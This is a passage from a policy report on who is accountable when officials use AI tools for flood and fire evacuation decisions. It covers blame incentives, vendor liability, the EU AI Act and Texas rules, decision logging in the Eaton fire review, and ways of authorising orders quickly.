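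Participants with one action left could still reject it, but doing nothing couldn't save the drone. Across all groups, people rejected every option in fewer than 2% of decisions. The researchers call such an option a "pseudo-choice" and warn designers against using one to make oversight look real. An evacuation screen that offers only "approve" and "dismiss" could have the same defect if an official who dismisses the alert cannot evacuate a smaller area or send a warning instead.

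The groups did not differ in how responsible they held the developer. The paper's abstract reports no difference for the AI either, but the detailed results show one between the one-action and six-action groups. In general, participants gave the AI and its developer similar shares of responsibility, as if the software were a moral agent, which most philosophers would deny.

The participants were lay people who rated themselves after a simulated crash that they could not have prevented, with nothing at stake. The AI had made no mistakes until then. The experiment did not measure how a victim's family, a jury or an inquiry would divide the blame, and their judgements might differ. An official with no real choice could feel almost blameless and still be the only person legally responsible, which is the situation Elish described.

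### Two wrong decisions at the river

The riverside streets in Texas can show who might be blamed. In both of the following cases, the flood is deep and fast, the judge does not order an evacuation, and three people die whom an order would have saved.

In the first case, the tool gives a 0.2% chance of such a flood, below the 0.5% threshold, and recommends not evacuating. The judge follows the advice. The tool was wrong because an upstream gauge had stopped sending data. If the screen looked normal and nobody had reported anything unusual, the judge had the authority to order an evacuation but no good reason to. Most of the blame then belongs to whoever built or bought a tool that doesn't show when a gauge has stopped reporting. But if the screen showed that the last reading was 90 minutes old and a deputy had phoned to say that the creek was rising fast, the judge had contrary evidence and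 time to check it, and the tool's recommendation is a poor excuse for the decision.

In the second case, the tool correctly gives a 20% chance and recommends evacuating, and the judge overrides it. If the judge did so because the last two evacuations were false alarms, that was a bad reason. Even if another false alarm led a tenth of residents to ignore the next order, the threshold for evacuating would be only 9.5%. But suppose the only road out was already under water, which was missing from the tool's data, and the judge sent deputies to get people to walk uphill. Then the override was sound, even though three people died.

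The judge's moral responsibility therefore depends on what the judge knew, what the judge could have checked, and whether the judge's reasons were good. Whether the judge agreed with the tool matters little. Political answerability should depend on the same questions, although grieving voters may not ask them. A Texas judge would probably face no legal liability in any of the four versions. In Spain, prosecutors might investigate the judge who dismissed the deputy's call and the one who was tired of false alarms.

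### Does the tool push officials to defer?

An inquiry may still treat the two cases differently. The judge who followed the tool can put part of the blame on it, while reporters would write that the other judge's county ignored its own warning system. An official who expects this has a reason unrelated to the flood risk to agree with the tool.

The size of the effect is easy to work out for an official who cares only about avoiding blame. Call the blame for a missed flood M and the blame for a false alarm F. Such an official orders an evacuation when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, or in other words when:

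p > F ÷ (F + M)

The amounts of blame in this table are invented.

| Situation | Blame for a missed flood | Blame for a false alarm | Orders an evacuation if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 100 | 10 | 9% |
| Tool recommends evacuating | 200 | 5 | 2% |
| Tool recommends waiting | 50 | 20 | 29% |

An official who privately puts the chance of flooding at 20% will order an evacuation if there is no tool, but not if a tool has recommended waiting. This would happen even if the official gave the tool's estimate no weight, so it adds to any effect of overreliance.

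Some evidence from medicine suggests that people do assign blame this way. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked members of the public to act as jurors in a case about a radiologist who missed an abnormality on a scan. These mock jurors were more likely to side against the radiologist if an AI had flagged the abnormality than if the AI had missed it too. Nobody seems to have run the equivalent experiment on evacuation orders, where the public may judge an elected official more or less harshly than a doctor.

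When a tool's correct warning is on record, officials find it harder to excuse inaction, and sometimes it should be harder. In Valencia the judge has spent about two years working out who knew what and when. If a tool had recommended an alert at 5:20 p.m., and the system had recorded that Argüeso opened the recommendation at 5:22, he would have found it very difficult to claim ignorance. Officials who know that such records are kept may act sooner.

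A tool's record can help expose a late evacuation decision only if the tool raised the alarm. In its worst region, Google's river model caught roughly 20% of five-year floods. With a tool like that, the record would show no recommendation to evacuate for about 80% of such floods, and officials could cite that in their defense. The record is more likely to expose a late decision for hurricanes, which are forecast days ahead. For flash floods, it could just as easily excuse one, unless the inquiry also asks what the official had learned from people at the river.

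An official could also avoid looking at the tool, so that no record shows they saw its recommendation. The Valencian judge's response to claims of ignorance suggests this would be a risky defence, at least in Spain.

### What the vendor owes

Software companies usually limit their liability by contract. They typically supply the product "as is", state that the customer makes all decisions, exclude indirect losses, and cap their liability at the past year's fees. If the county pays $40,000 a year for the river tool and the flood causes a $30 million loss, the cap covers about 0.13% of it. Even that money would go to the county for its own losses, which may be small because families can rarely sue the county successfully.

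The families never signed the contract, so its cap does not automatically bind them. They could sue the company for negligence or for selling a defective product, but American courts have not settled when software counts as a product. The company would also argue that a human made the final decision, and that the judge's failure to question the advice caused the deaths.

In Texas, a company can reduce the damages it owes by arguing that the official who made the decision, the "human in the loop", was responsible. Juries there divide responsibility by percentage, and a defendant can ask them to assign a share to someone who is immune. Suppose a jury puts a family's loss at $3 million and assigns 70% of the responsibility to the county judge and 30% to the company. The company pays $900,000, and the family can't collect the other $2.1 million from anyone because the judge is immune.

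The European Union's new Product Liability Directive expressly counts software, including AI, as a product. It covers products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. A company can't use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person, and courts can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. But the directive doesn't treat information by itself as a product, so a court may have to decide whether a bad flood forecast is defective software or wrong information.

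A county with enough bargaining power can narrow the gap in its own contract. It can reasonably ask the vendor to accept liability, above the usual cap, for failures that only the vendor controls, such as a threshold changed in an update without notice or a screen that kept showing 0.2% after the gauge had failed. A small county with one employee will probably have to sign the standard terms.

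## What explanations and records do the rules require?

Los Angeles County hired two consulting firms to examine the night of the Eaton fire, and neither could establish whether anyone asked before midnight for west Altadena to be evacuated. The people involved remember it differently, and if anyone did make the request, nobody wrote it down. Few of the rules on AI and public records would have required a written record of it.

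### The disputed phone call

The dispute concerns a call from the operations chief in the field to the incident commander. McChrystal Group's first review, published in September 2025, reported that field staff recalled suggesting evacuation orders for the Altadena foothills "all the way to La Canada", the next city to the west. Command staff did not recall the suggestion.

Investigators from Citygate Associates, which the county hired in January 2026, obtained phone logs and texts. The call began at about 11:24 p.m. and lasted six minutes. At 11:30 the operations chief texted the numbers of two zones and wrote "Add those zones." Both zones were in Sierra Madre, on the eastern side of the fire, and were already under an evacuation order. At 11:32 the chief added, "All along the foothill." McChrystal Group amended its review in May 2026 to include the texts but changed no findings or recommendations.

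The last text is ambiguous. Citygate Associates interpreted it as emphasizing the two zones, which lie at the foot of the mountains. But west Altadena lies below the same mountains, so a chief who had just asked for evacuation orders across the whole foothills might have sent the same text.

Citygate Associates also note that the two chiefs spoke five more times that night and that neither reported discussing west Altadena. They argue that if the commander had misunderstood a request, the operations chief would have raised it again. That is reasonable but not conclusive, because a phone log shows only when people spoke, and the investigators had to rely on year-old memories for what they said.

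The official accounts differ in how confidently they describe this evidence. Citygate Associates say the wider request "could not be cross-verified". McChrystal Group says in its amendment that the texts "do not confirm" it. According to the Los Angeles County Fire Department's *County of Los Angeles Fire Department Releases Independent Investigation Findings* (2026), a text "confirmed" that the conversation was about Sierra Madre, not Altadena. The fire department overstates the evidence, because texts sent after a call can't show everything the callers discussed.

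#### "No failure" and its critics

Citygate Associates concluded that, given what the commanders knew, there was "no failure" on their part to request orders for west Altadena sooner. In LAist's *New report on Eaton Fire evacuation alerts finds ‘no failure’ by officials*, Zaire Calvin, whose sister died in the fire, called the report another "slap in the face". Calvin had wanted details of any mistakes and felt that the report mostly blamed the conditions. In *Report finds no failures in Altadena fire evacuations* (2026), Botterell, a specialist in public warnings, called blaming poor intelligence a "traditional" deflection that doesn't improve future outcomes.

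Critics have also questioned the evidence used by Citygate Associates, which relied partly on FireGuard satellite maps showing that the main fire had not reached west Altadena by midnight. The Miami Herald reported that this data misses spot fires and windblown embers, while emergency call records show small fires spreading west. Citygate's own timeline includes a request at 11:40 p.m. to evacuate a home west of Lake Avenue.

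On December 1, 2026, the California State Auditor reported that nine groups of zones in the Eaton fire received phone alerts only when the fire was within half a mile or had already arrived, according to MyNewsLA's *Audit Finds Delayed Alerts in Palisades, Eaton Fires* (2026). All 19 deaths were in those zones, but the auditors did not establish that late or missing alerts contributed to any deaths.

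The audit is compatible with Citygate's finding that the order for west Altadena went out ahead of the main fire front. By Citygate's account, the front was about two blocks east of Lake Avenue 28 minutes after the order, so the order was not far ahead of it.

#### What a complete log could have settled

If someone had written "Operations asks for orders, Altadena foothills to La Cañada" at 11:30 p.m., along with the commander's answer, nobody would have had to interpret a four-word text 16 months later. A complete log would also have shown whether the commander heard about the building on fire west of Lake Avenue at 11:49 p.m., and what happened in the 42 minutes between the 2:18 a.m. radio report and the direction to send new orders.

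A log might not have revealed a misunderstanding, because people write down what they think they heard. If the chief meant the whole foothills and the commander heard two zones, the commander would have written "two zones". Reading the entry back to the caller would probably have exposed the mistake.

Nobody on the ground could see where the fire was in the canyons, so no log could have recorded it. Even if people agreed on every fact, they could still disagree about whether scattered house fires justified an evacuation warning.

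In 2025, investigators could be sure that no commander had seen the maps. The fire department has since started using FireGuard and is testing another satellite service, so after the next fire, investigators will need to know which images each commander opened and when.

### Explaining the model, one output or the decision

When people ask for an "explanation" of an evacuation decision made with AI, they may want any of the following.

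| What needs explaining | Who can explain it | Example for the riverside streets |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The vendor | "We trained it on 30 years of river records. On small, steep rivers its 10% forecasts are too low." |
| One output | The software, with the emergency manager checking | "The chance rose from 10% to 30% because the upstream gauge rose two feet in 15 minutes." |
| The human decision | The county judge | "I ordered people out at 30% because the water would be deep and the streets take two hours to clear." |

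A county needs an explanation of the model before it buys the tool, and an explanation of the output while there is still time to question it. Residents and investigators mostly want the reasons for the decision. Even a complete explanation of the model might not show why the county judge waited to order an evacuation.

When a language model explains one of its recommendations, it generates the explanation in the same way as any other text, so the reasons it gives may not be what produced the recommendation. A record of the explanation is good evidence of what the official read, but only weakly supports conclusions about how the software worked.

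### Is an evacuation tool "high-risk" under the EU AI Act?

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, applies its main record-keeping rules to "high-risk" systems. An annex lists most of them by purpose. The entry closest to evacuation covers software that evaluates and classifies emergency calls, dispatches police, firefighters or medical crews, sets priorities for dispatching them, or triages emergency patients. That entry doesn't mention evacuation orders, flood forecasts or public alerts.

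If the mayor of a French commune used several AI tools on the night of a river flood, the Act would probably treat them as follows.

| What the tool does | High-risk? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks emergency calls from flooded houses | Yes | It classifies emergency calls |
| Chooses which street the rescue boats visit first | Yes | It sets priorities for dispatch |
| Forecasts when water will reach the houses | Probably not | No entry covers flood forecasts |
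| Recommends evacuating the riverside | Probably not | It advises on instructions to residents, not on where to send responders |
| Controls traffic lights on the way out | Possibly | Another entry covers safety components used in managing road traffic |
| Drafts the alert | Probably not | A separate rule covers AI-written text |

A small extra feature could make a tool high-risk. If a tool that recommends evacuations also ranks the streets where firefighters should knock on doors, that feature probably sets priorities for dispatch. A tool on the list can still be exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk and does only a limited job, such as preparing information for a person to assess. The vendor must then document why it thinks the exemption applies.

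Software that advises the mayor on moving 600 people before the flood probably doesn't have to meet the high-risk rules, even though software that sorts calls from 20 stranded households does. The European Commission can add new uses to the high-risk list, so this could change.

The high-risk rules also do not apply yet. The Act set August 2, 2026, as the starting date for systems on this list, but EU legislators agreed that year to postpone it to December 2, 2027. Under the Act's transition rules, older systems made for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

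#### What the high-risk rules ask for

If a tool does count as high-risk, the rules cover both the company that makes it and the public body that uses it.

- **Logging.** The system must automatically record events that help people identify risks and monitor how it works. For most systems, the Act doesn't list the exact fields.
- **Transparency.** The vendor must supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its known limits and how to interpret its output.
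- **Human oversight.** The design must let people understand the system's limits, disregard or override its output, and stop it. The public body must give this job to people with the necessary training, authority and support.
- **Log retention.** The vendor and the public body must each keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law says otherwise.
- **Explanation to the public.** For most systems on the list, a person who suffers a serious adverse effect from a decision based on the system's output can ask the public body what part the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were.

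Only the right to an explanation deals directly with the human decision, and someone has to ask for the explanation. The logging rule covers what the software did, so the automatic log could be complete even if a mayor overrode a recommendation without writing down a reason.

Six months is also too short a time to keep logs for a disaster inquiry. If Los Angeles County had kept logs from the Eaton fire for only six months, it could have deleted them in July 2025, two months before the first review came out and six months before the county hired Citygate. The Valencia investigation will have lasted about two and a half years by April 2027. An agency would be wise to keep logs from any serious incident until the inquiries and lawsuits are over.

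#### AI-written alerts

Since August 2, 2026, the Act has also required a public body to disclose when AI wrote text that it publishes to inform people about a matter of public interest. The body is exempt if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A mayor who reads an AI-drafted flood alert before sending it would probably qualify, so the alert wouldn't have to use any of its few characters on a disclaimer. The exemption probably wouldn't cover a duty officer who approves forty messages without reading them.

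### What US federal rules require, and whom they bind

The main federal rule is M-25-21, an April 2025 memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget on how federal agencies must manage "high-impact" AI. AI counts as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as people's health and safety. AI that performs safety-critical functions in emergency services is presumed to be high-impact.

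Federal agencies had until April 2026 to put minimum practices in place for these systems. They must test a system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train the people who operate it, and provide suitable human oversight. People affected by a decision should have access to human review and an appeal where appropriate. An agency that can't comply must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.

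Most of these requirements concern the model. The memo doesn't require a log entry for each output, or require officials to record why they accepted or rejected it. An appeal is also of little use to a family that has to leave within an hour.

The memo binds federal agencies such as FEMA and the National Weather Service, but not the county judge. If FEMA added machine learning to HURREVAC, it would have to consider whether the new feature was high-impact. The memo still wouldn't specify what a county official should record after reading the screen. It also doesn't cover a county that buys its own flood tool from a private company.

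The term "principal basis" is open to interpretation, even for federal forecasters. The National Hurricane Center could reasonably argue that no single AI output is the principal basis for its forecast, because its forecasters combine many models. That argument would be much weaker for a product that sends one model's recommendation straight to an official.

### State AI laws

State laws fill only part of this gap. Texas passed two relevant laws in 2025. The first, Senate Bill 1964, directs a state department to write an AI code of ethics and minimum standards, which local governments must adopt. The strictest standards apply to "heightened scrutiny" systems, which make or largely determine decisions that significantly affect a person's access to a government service. These standards include documenting a system's performance and known security risks before using it.

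The Texas law has a gap similar to the EU Act's, because it was written mainly for decisions about individuals, whereas an evacuation order covers everyone in an area. Such an order isn't obviously a decision about access to a government service. A tool that decided which residents got a seat on an evacuation bus would fit the law's definition better.

The other Texas law, the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires government bodies to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system. A county chatbot that answers questions about evacuation routes would need a notice. If a sheriff sends a text alert that a language model drafted, the alert probably wouldn't need one, because the resident isn't interacting with the model.

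California requires state agencies to disclose when generative AI communicates directly with people about government services and benefits. Because that rule applies to state agencies, it doesn't determine what records a county must keep. Colorado's much-delayed AI law concerns decisions about individuals in areas such as jobs, loans and housing, and isn't aimed at evacuation orders.

### Public-records law and the incident activity log

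Older rules that don't mention AI may matter more to a county. Under the Texas Public Information Act, people can request information that officials create or hold in connection with public business, including a text about an evacuation on an official's personal phone. This can also include records that a company keeps for the county, if the county has a right to access them.

Public-records laws generally give access to existing records but don't require a county judge to write an explanation if none exists. They also have exceptions, including for some trade secrets, privileged legal advice and information connected with lawsuits. A resident might therefore get the evacuation order and the judge's texts but not the details of the vendor's model.

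Emergency responders can record events as they happen on FEMA's activity log, ICS Form 214, which has space for a person's name and role and for notable activities with their times. The form's instructions mention tasks assigned, tasks completed and difficulties encountered. An official could use it to record an AI recommendation and the response to it, but the form has no fields for a model version or the age of a gauge reading.

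The table compares what the main rules ask for.

| Rule | Whom it binds | The model | One output | The human decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules (from December 2027) | Vendors and users of listed systems | Instructions on accuracy and limits | Automatic logs; people must be able to interpret the output | Main elements, if an affected person asks |
| M-25-21 | Federal agencies | Testing, impact assessment and monitoring | No set log entry | Human review or appeal where appropriate |
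| Texas Senate Bill 1964 | State and local government | Documentation, mainly for heightened-scrutiny systems | No set log entry | No written reason for each decision |
| Public-records law | Public bodies | Existing records | Existing records | Existing records |
| ICS Form 214 | Responders who use the form | Nothing | Only if someone notes it | Notable actions, with reasons optional |

A Texas county could follow every rule that applies to it and still be unable to show what its county judge saw or why the judge decided to wait.

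### A complete log entry for the riverside streets

To support accountability, an audit trail has to connect the software's output to the official's decision. The invented entry below does this for the Texas river. In it, the tool recommends an evacuation shortly before 2:00 a.m., the latest safe time to order one.

| Field | Entry | Who or what fills it in |
|---|---|---|
| Time of forecast | Started 1:52 a.m., finished 1:53 | Software |
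| Model version | River model 4.2, updated May 3 | Software |
| Data and their age | Upstream gauge, 8 minutes; radar rainfall, 3 minutes; water sensor at the Mill Road crossing, 2 hours 10 minutes | Software |
| Output | Evacuate the riverside zone now, by the Mill Road crossing | Software |
| Uncertainty | 30% chance that water reaches the streets by 5:00 (range 15% to 45%); likely arrival 4:30 to 5:45 | Software |
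| Trigger | 15%, adopted by the county on March 10 | Software |
| What the screen showed | Saved image: 30%, a map and the route. The range needed an extra click. Nothing marked the crossing data as old | Software |
| Who saw it | Coordinator opened it at 1:54 but did not open the range. County judge heard the result by phone at 1:56 | Software and coordinator |
| Other information | Deputy reported at 1:55 that the Mill Road crossing was under water | Coordinator |
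| Decision | At 1:59 the county judge ordered the evacuation, by the highway junction instead of Mill Road | Coordinator, who read it back to the judge |
| Reason | "Thirty percent is well above our trigger and clearing takes two hours. The deputy says the crossing is flooded, so I am changing the route." | County judge |
| Alert | Judge approved the text at 2:03; system sent it at 2:05 | Software |
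| Time of writing | Judge dictated the reason at 2:07 | Software |

The judge accepted the advice to evacuate but rejected the route. A form with only "accepted" and "overrode" boxes could not have recorded both decisions, and would have made the tool look either entirely right or entirely wrong.

The route was bad because the data was old. The crossing's sensor had last reported at 11:43 p.m., when the road was still dry, and the screen didn't mark the reading as old. The vendor could use this entry to fix the display. If the deputy hadn't called and people had driven into the water, the entry would also have shown that nobody had told the coordinator or the judge that the reading was out of date.

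The saved image matters because a log of the software's calculations doesn't show what people saw. The model had produced a range of 15% to 45%, but the judge heard only "30%". Investigators who had the model's full output but not the image of the screen might wrongly assume the judge knew about the range.

To check a forecast later, engineers need the original data and the same version of the model. Vendors update their models, and version 4.3 might give a different forecast than version 4.2 from the same gauge readings. If the vendor has deleted version 4.2, engineers can still see the original forecast but can't rerun it.

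The software should also save the forecasts that raise no alarm. Otherwise, no one can tell from the log that the tool missed a flood or had stopped working. A forecast every 15 minutes produces 35,040 entries a year, which a computer can easily store automatically. The official needs to add a reason only when the tool recommends something or when they act without a recommendation.

### Why the record may still fall short

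#### Logs written afterwards

People often write their logs after the emergency has eased, when they know how it ended. A judge writing at noon after a deadly flood may sincerely remember being more worried at 2:00 a.m. than they were. Each entry should therefore include both the time of the event and the time of writing. The system should also keep the original text when someone corrects an entry.

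Official reviews can't be relied on to fill the gaps quickly. LAist (2026) reported that since 2017, California's Office of Emergency Services had completed only six of the more than 100 after-action reports due after disasters proclaimed by governors, with another 18 in progress. The report on the 2017 Thomas fire was still unfinished more than 2,900 days after firefighters contained the fire.

A review can only be as good as the records it draws on. McChrystal Group's first review found "a lack of clear documentation and communication processes" in Los Angeles County, according to LAist's *LA County report on Eaton and Palisades fires finds failings*. FireRescue1 reported that the review did not explain what had delayed the alerts to west Altadena.

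#### Records that the vendor keeps

The most detailed records usually sit on the vendor's servers. A county may have a contractual right to them but still struggle to get them if the vendor closes, changes its software or considers the data a trade secret. If a lawsuit follows, the vendor may also be a defendant, which gives it a reason to share as little as possible. A county can avoid much of this trouble by receiving its own copy of each entry as it is recorded.

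That copy should be stored on a local device as well as online, so that the log continues if a storm cuts the internet connection. Buyers can't just take a vendor's word that its record-keeping is sound, because RAND found that buyers rarely get assurance they can verify.

#### Fear of lawsuits

An honest log can help the other side in court, so an official might write "reviewed forecast, continued to monitor" instead of "waited because the last two evacuations were false alarms". The vague entry is safer for the official but nearly useless for understanding the decision.

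Lawyers may also keep the supporting evidence private. Los Angeles County hired Citygate through its own lawyers, and according to a footnote in the public report, the firm's work remains confidential and legally privileged. Residents may therefore never see the interview notes behind the conclusions. There is a reasonable case for confidentiality, because staff may speak more freely, but it also makes it harder for critics to check a finding of "no failure", which depends on what the commanders said they knew.

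Keeping no record is risky too. Courts can penalise a party that destroys evidence when it expects a lawsuit, and an official who had good reasons for a decision may be unable to prove it without a record.

#### Time spent typing

The people with the most to record often have little time to record it. From about 10:15 p.m. on the night of the Eaton fire, dispatchers forwarded emergency calls from the fire area to the operations chief because they had no crews left to send. A one-minute log entry for each of the 30 or so building fires between 1:00 and 2:00 a.m. would have taken half of that hour.

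The judge's reason in the example is 25 words long and would take about 40 seconds to type or ten seconds to dictate. The judge dictated it two minutes after the alert went out, so this didn't delay the evacuation. Speech recognition can get street names wrong, especially over wind and sirens, so the system should keep the audio as well as the text.

A large command post can assign someone solely to keep the log, but for an agency with one employee, a recording of the phone calls may be the best log it can manage during an emergency. In California, recording a confidential call generally requires the consent of everyone on it, so an agency would have to get its staff's consent beforehand. A recording of the 11:24 p.m. call would have shown whether the operations chief asked for evacuation orders in west Altadena, without either chief having to write anything down.

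## How can an agency act faster while keeping a named person responsible?

An agency can act faster if it decides before an emergency what condition calls for an evacuation, which streets to empty, and who on duty may confirm the order. The elected official is then responsible for the rule, and the duty officer is responsible for applying it. For most floods, this is quicker than asking the elected official to approve each order and safer than letting software send the order without human confirmation.

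### Four ways to authorise an order

A county judge could authorise evacuations in any of these ways:

1. Case-by-case approval. Staff phone the judge each time, and nothing goes out until the judge agrees.
2. Agreed trigger. The judge signs a standing order in advance, for example to evacuate the riverside streets when the chance of a moderate flood reaches 15%. On the night, a duty officer checks the data and confirms the order.
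3. Timed release. When the forecast reaches the trigger, software prepares the order and sends it after ten minutes unless the duty officer stops it.
4. Automatic alert. Software sends the message as soon as a forecast or gauge reaches the trigger.

| | Speed | False alarms | If no one answers the phone | Who can answer for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case-by-case approval | Slow, because each call takes time | Few, if the judge has time to check | Nothing goes out | The judge |
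| Agreed trigger | Minutes | Depends on the threshold; the duty officer can catch errors | The call passes to a deputy | The judge for the rule, the duty officer for confirming it |
| Timed release | A fixed wait | More, because unreviewed errors go out | The order goes out | The judge for the rule; the duty officer only if they saw the message |
| Automatic alert | Seconds | Most, unless the sensors are very reliable | Makes no difference | Whoever adopted and runs the system |

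A judge who is woken five minutes before the deadline has little real chance to decide, so case-by-case approval may provide less accountability than it appears to, even though one official makes the whole decision. If the trigger is agreed in advance, the judge can set the threshold during the day and question a forecaster about it. The duty officer then only has to check that the data are sound and that nothing at the river calls for a different order.

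Texas law gives county judges and mayors the power to order an evacuation, so a county there should ask its lawyer whether a standing order would be valid. If not, the duty officer could still send an alert advising people to move to higher ground while someone tries to reach the judge.

The plan also has to name people. At a meeting in Hunt about Kerr County's new flood warning system, residents asked who would make the life-saving decisions. The manager of the Upper Guadalupe River Authority replied, "Right now it's UGRA and Kerr County," according to Courier Texas. That answer names two organisations but doesn't tell residents who should be awake to decide. Kerr County has promised to document and test every decision point. But in early July 2026, two weeks before the next major flood, the plan for activating the sirens was still a "work in progress", as Satija and Grunau (2026) reported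 in *Kerr County has new flood sirens*.

### Agreed triggers in Nigeria and Texas

The charity GiveDirectly used an agreed trigger to pay people before the 2024 floods in Kogi State, Nigeria. GiveDirectly's *How AI helped send cash just before floods hit in Nigeria* (2025) describes months of preparation. Staff chose six districts using wealth data, local advice and Google's data on past floods. About 38,000 people registered by dialling a short code, and the charity confirmed 4,600 of them as eligible after phone calls and visits.

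The trigger was a forecast that 20% of a community's area would flood. A hydrology firm turned Google's Flood Hub forecasts into flood maps, and staff checked the forecasts every day against water levels that residents reported. GiveDirectly credits the residents with catching early floods that the AI alone might have missed.

Between August 29 and October 6, staff sent $105 each to 3,250 people, at least 15 days before the floods peaked on October 21. They paused payments in two districts to resolve identity problems and paid the other 1,400 people on October 24, three days after the peak. About 30% of recipients therefore lost all the time gained by the forecast because paperwork was unfinished. According to the report's summary, all 4,600 payments were made before the peak, but the report's own dates contradict this.

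A GiveDirectly manager told the podcast Digital Humanitarian that registering people beforehand let the charity release money in under 48 hours. That is fast for aid but far too slow for a flash flood. A false alarm also does less harm with payments than with evacuations, because cash still helps a poor family if the flood never comes. An International Rescue Committee (2023) study in northeast Nigeria provides better evidence than GiveDirectly's own surveys that paying early is worthwhile. It found that households paid before a flood prepared more and invested more than households paid after it.

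In Texas, a much simpler trigger worked on July 4, 2025. Constantine, an official in Kendall County, which is downstream of Kerr County, had set his own alarms for the level of the Guadalupe River. They woke him at around 4 a.m., KSAT (2025) reported. The volunteer fire department in the town of Comfort had a command post running by 4:30, and the first phone alert went out before 5:30, when forecasters still hadn't reached Kerr County's coordinator.

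Constantine's alarms woke the right person, but no order seems to have been agreed in advance, and up to 90 minutes passed before the alert. Comfort is far enough downstream to have had that time, and everyone there survived, but a camp near the headwaters would not have had it.

### Orders that go out unless someone stops them

Timed release, which sends an order by default if nobody responds in time, protects people when the duty officer is asleep, but it also sends mistaken orders that an awake officer would have caught. Suppose a forecast reaches the trigger on 100 nights, and a flood follows on 20 of them. Nobody responds on ten of the 100 nights, including two with floods. Compared with requiring confirmation, timed release would add ten orders, two for floods that would otherwise have had no order and eight on nights without a flood.

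Those ten orders cost $1.5 million at $150,000 each. They avert $60 million in losses if the floods are deep and fast, which makes timed release clearly worthwhile, but only $400,000 if the floods are shallow. A list of deputies to call would reduce the number of nights when nobody answers, so the default would matter less.

Accountability is harder to preserve. Silence from the duty officer could mean that they agreed, were asleep or had a dead phone. If they never saw the message, nobody with authority made a decision that night, and only the judge who adopted the rule can give reasons for the order. The wait must also be long enough for the officer to check something, because a ten-second wait would make the system effectively automatic.

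The Texas Water Development Board's *Flash Flood Warning Siren Guide* (2026) lists semi-automatic activation as an option for sirens, but no county appears to have published results for evacuation orders sent this way. A cautious county could use timed release for evacuation warnings, which are easier to withdraw than orders, and require a person to confirm any order.

### Automatic alerts for earthquakes and floods

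Earthquake alerts have to be automatic. *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2026) evaluated Google's system, which uses motion sensors in phones, in a magnitude 6.2 earthquake in Türkiye. The system detected the earthquake in 5.31 seconds and alerted more than 16 million people. The median warning for weak shaking was 56 seconds.

False alerts from Google's earthquake warning system are rare. *Las alertas de Google ofrecen advertencias de terremotos rápidas y baratas*, a summary on the website of the Argentine university UNDEF, says Google's researchers counted three in 1,279 events. Speed is still a problem. *Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2025) reports that 36% of people who gave feedback got the alert before the shaking, 28% during it and 23% after it.

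The American system, ShakeAlert, sent an alert on December 4, 2025, for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada that never happened. People as far as the San Francisco Bay Area received it. USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) traces the error to five seismometers. Three gave false readings because of a communications fault, one malfunctioned, and one picked up local noise. The software's safeguards did not stop the alert. ShakeAlert's operations lead told KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, that it was the system's first completely false alert.

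Members of Congress then asked the director of USGS, the federal agency that runs ShakeAlert, what had gone wrong and what criteria determine when alerts go out (Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin, 2025). The director therefore had to explain an alert that nobody had decided to send. With automatic systems, the people who design, test and maintain them are accountable.

The same approach suits floods poorly. An earthquake alert responds to an earthquake that has already started, but a flood forecast can justify an evacuation at a probability of 15%, and most orders issued at that probability will be false alarms. A needless evacuation is also more dangerous than a needless earthquake alert, because it can send families onto wet roads at night rather than under a table for a few seconds.

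Automation makes more sense for a siren that responds to measured water levels and signals people to walk uphill. iNFOnews' *A small Texas community where everyone survived flooding has sirens* describes one in Comfort that a sensor on Cypress Creek can set off. Firefighters can also sound it by hand, and they decided to do so at around 10 a.m. on July 4, according to the fire service association CTIF. The manual option matters because a sensor on one creek can't detect every flood.

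The Texas Water Development Board lets each community choose between manual and automatic sirens. In its guide, the board says automation reduces delays at night and on holidays but may cause more false alarms. It recommends requiring two triggers before a siren sounds, unless the flood is life-threatening or someone has seen it. The ShakeAlert failure shows why the two triggers should come from different sources. Two gauges on the same radio link can fail together, so it is better to combine a gauge reading with a report from a deputy at the bridge.

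### A time budget for 106 minutes

In a hypothetical county with the same lead time as Hunt, 106 minutes, a flood warning arrives at 1:00 a.m. and the water will reach a riverside neighbourhood of 240 people at 2:46. Residents need 15 minutes to wake up and get moving, and clearing the area takes another 40. With a ten-minute safety margin, the alert must go out by 1:41.

| Step | Case-by-case approval (minutes) | Agreed trigger (minutes) |
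|---|---|---|
| Duty officer notices the warning | 5 | 5 |
| Reach the coordinator | 10 | 0 |
| Check the gauges and phone someone at the river | 10 | 6 |
| Reach the county judge | 12 | 0 |
| Decide | 10 | 2 |
| Choose the streets | 10 | 1 |
| Write and approve the alert | 10 | 2 |
| Send it | 5 | 4 |
| Total | 72 | 20 |
| Alert goes out | 2:12 a.m. | 1:20 a.m. |
| Last residents leave | 3:07 a.m. | 2:15 a.m. |

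Case-by-case approval leaves 126 people in the neighbourhood when the water arrives, even though no step takes longer than 12 minutes. If the agency uses the agreed trigger instead, everyone is out 31 minutes before the water arrives.

The difference grows when someone doesn't answer the phone. If reaching the judge takes 52 minutes, as long as forecasters needed to reach Kerr County's sheriff's office, the alert goes out at 2:52, six minutes after the water arrives. Under the agreed trigger, if the duty officer misses the first call and a deputy answers ten minutes later, the last residents still leave 21 minutes before the flood.

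Software alone would not quite be enough. If the county kept case-by-case approval but bought tools that cut choosing the streets to one minute and writing the alert to two, it would save 17 minutes. The alert would go out at 1:55, and 24 people would still be there at 2:46. The agreed trigger saves 52 minutes, 30 of them because no one has to reach the coordinator and the judge and because the decision takes less time. A printed zone map and a pre-written message could save most of the other 22 without AI.

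### Should officials decide before they see the advice?

Having people make their own decision before they see the AI's could reduce overreliance. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Not All Trust is the Same* with 300 online participants, of whom 298 finished.

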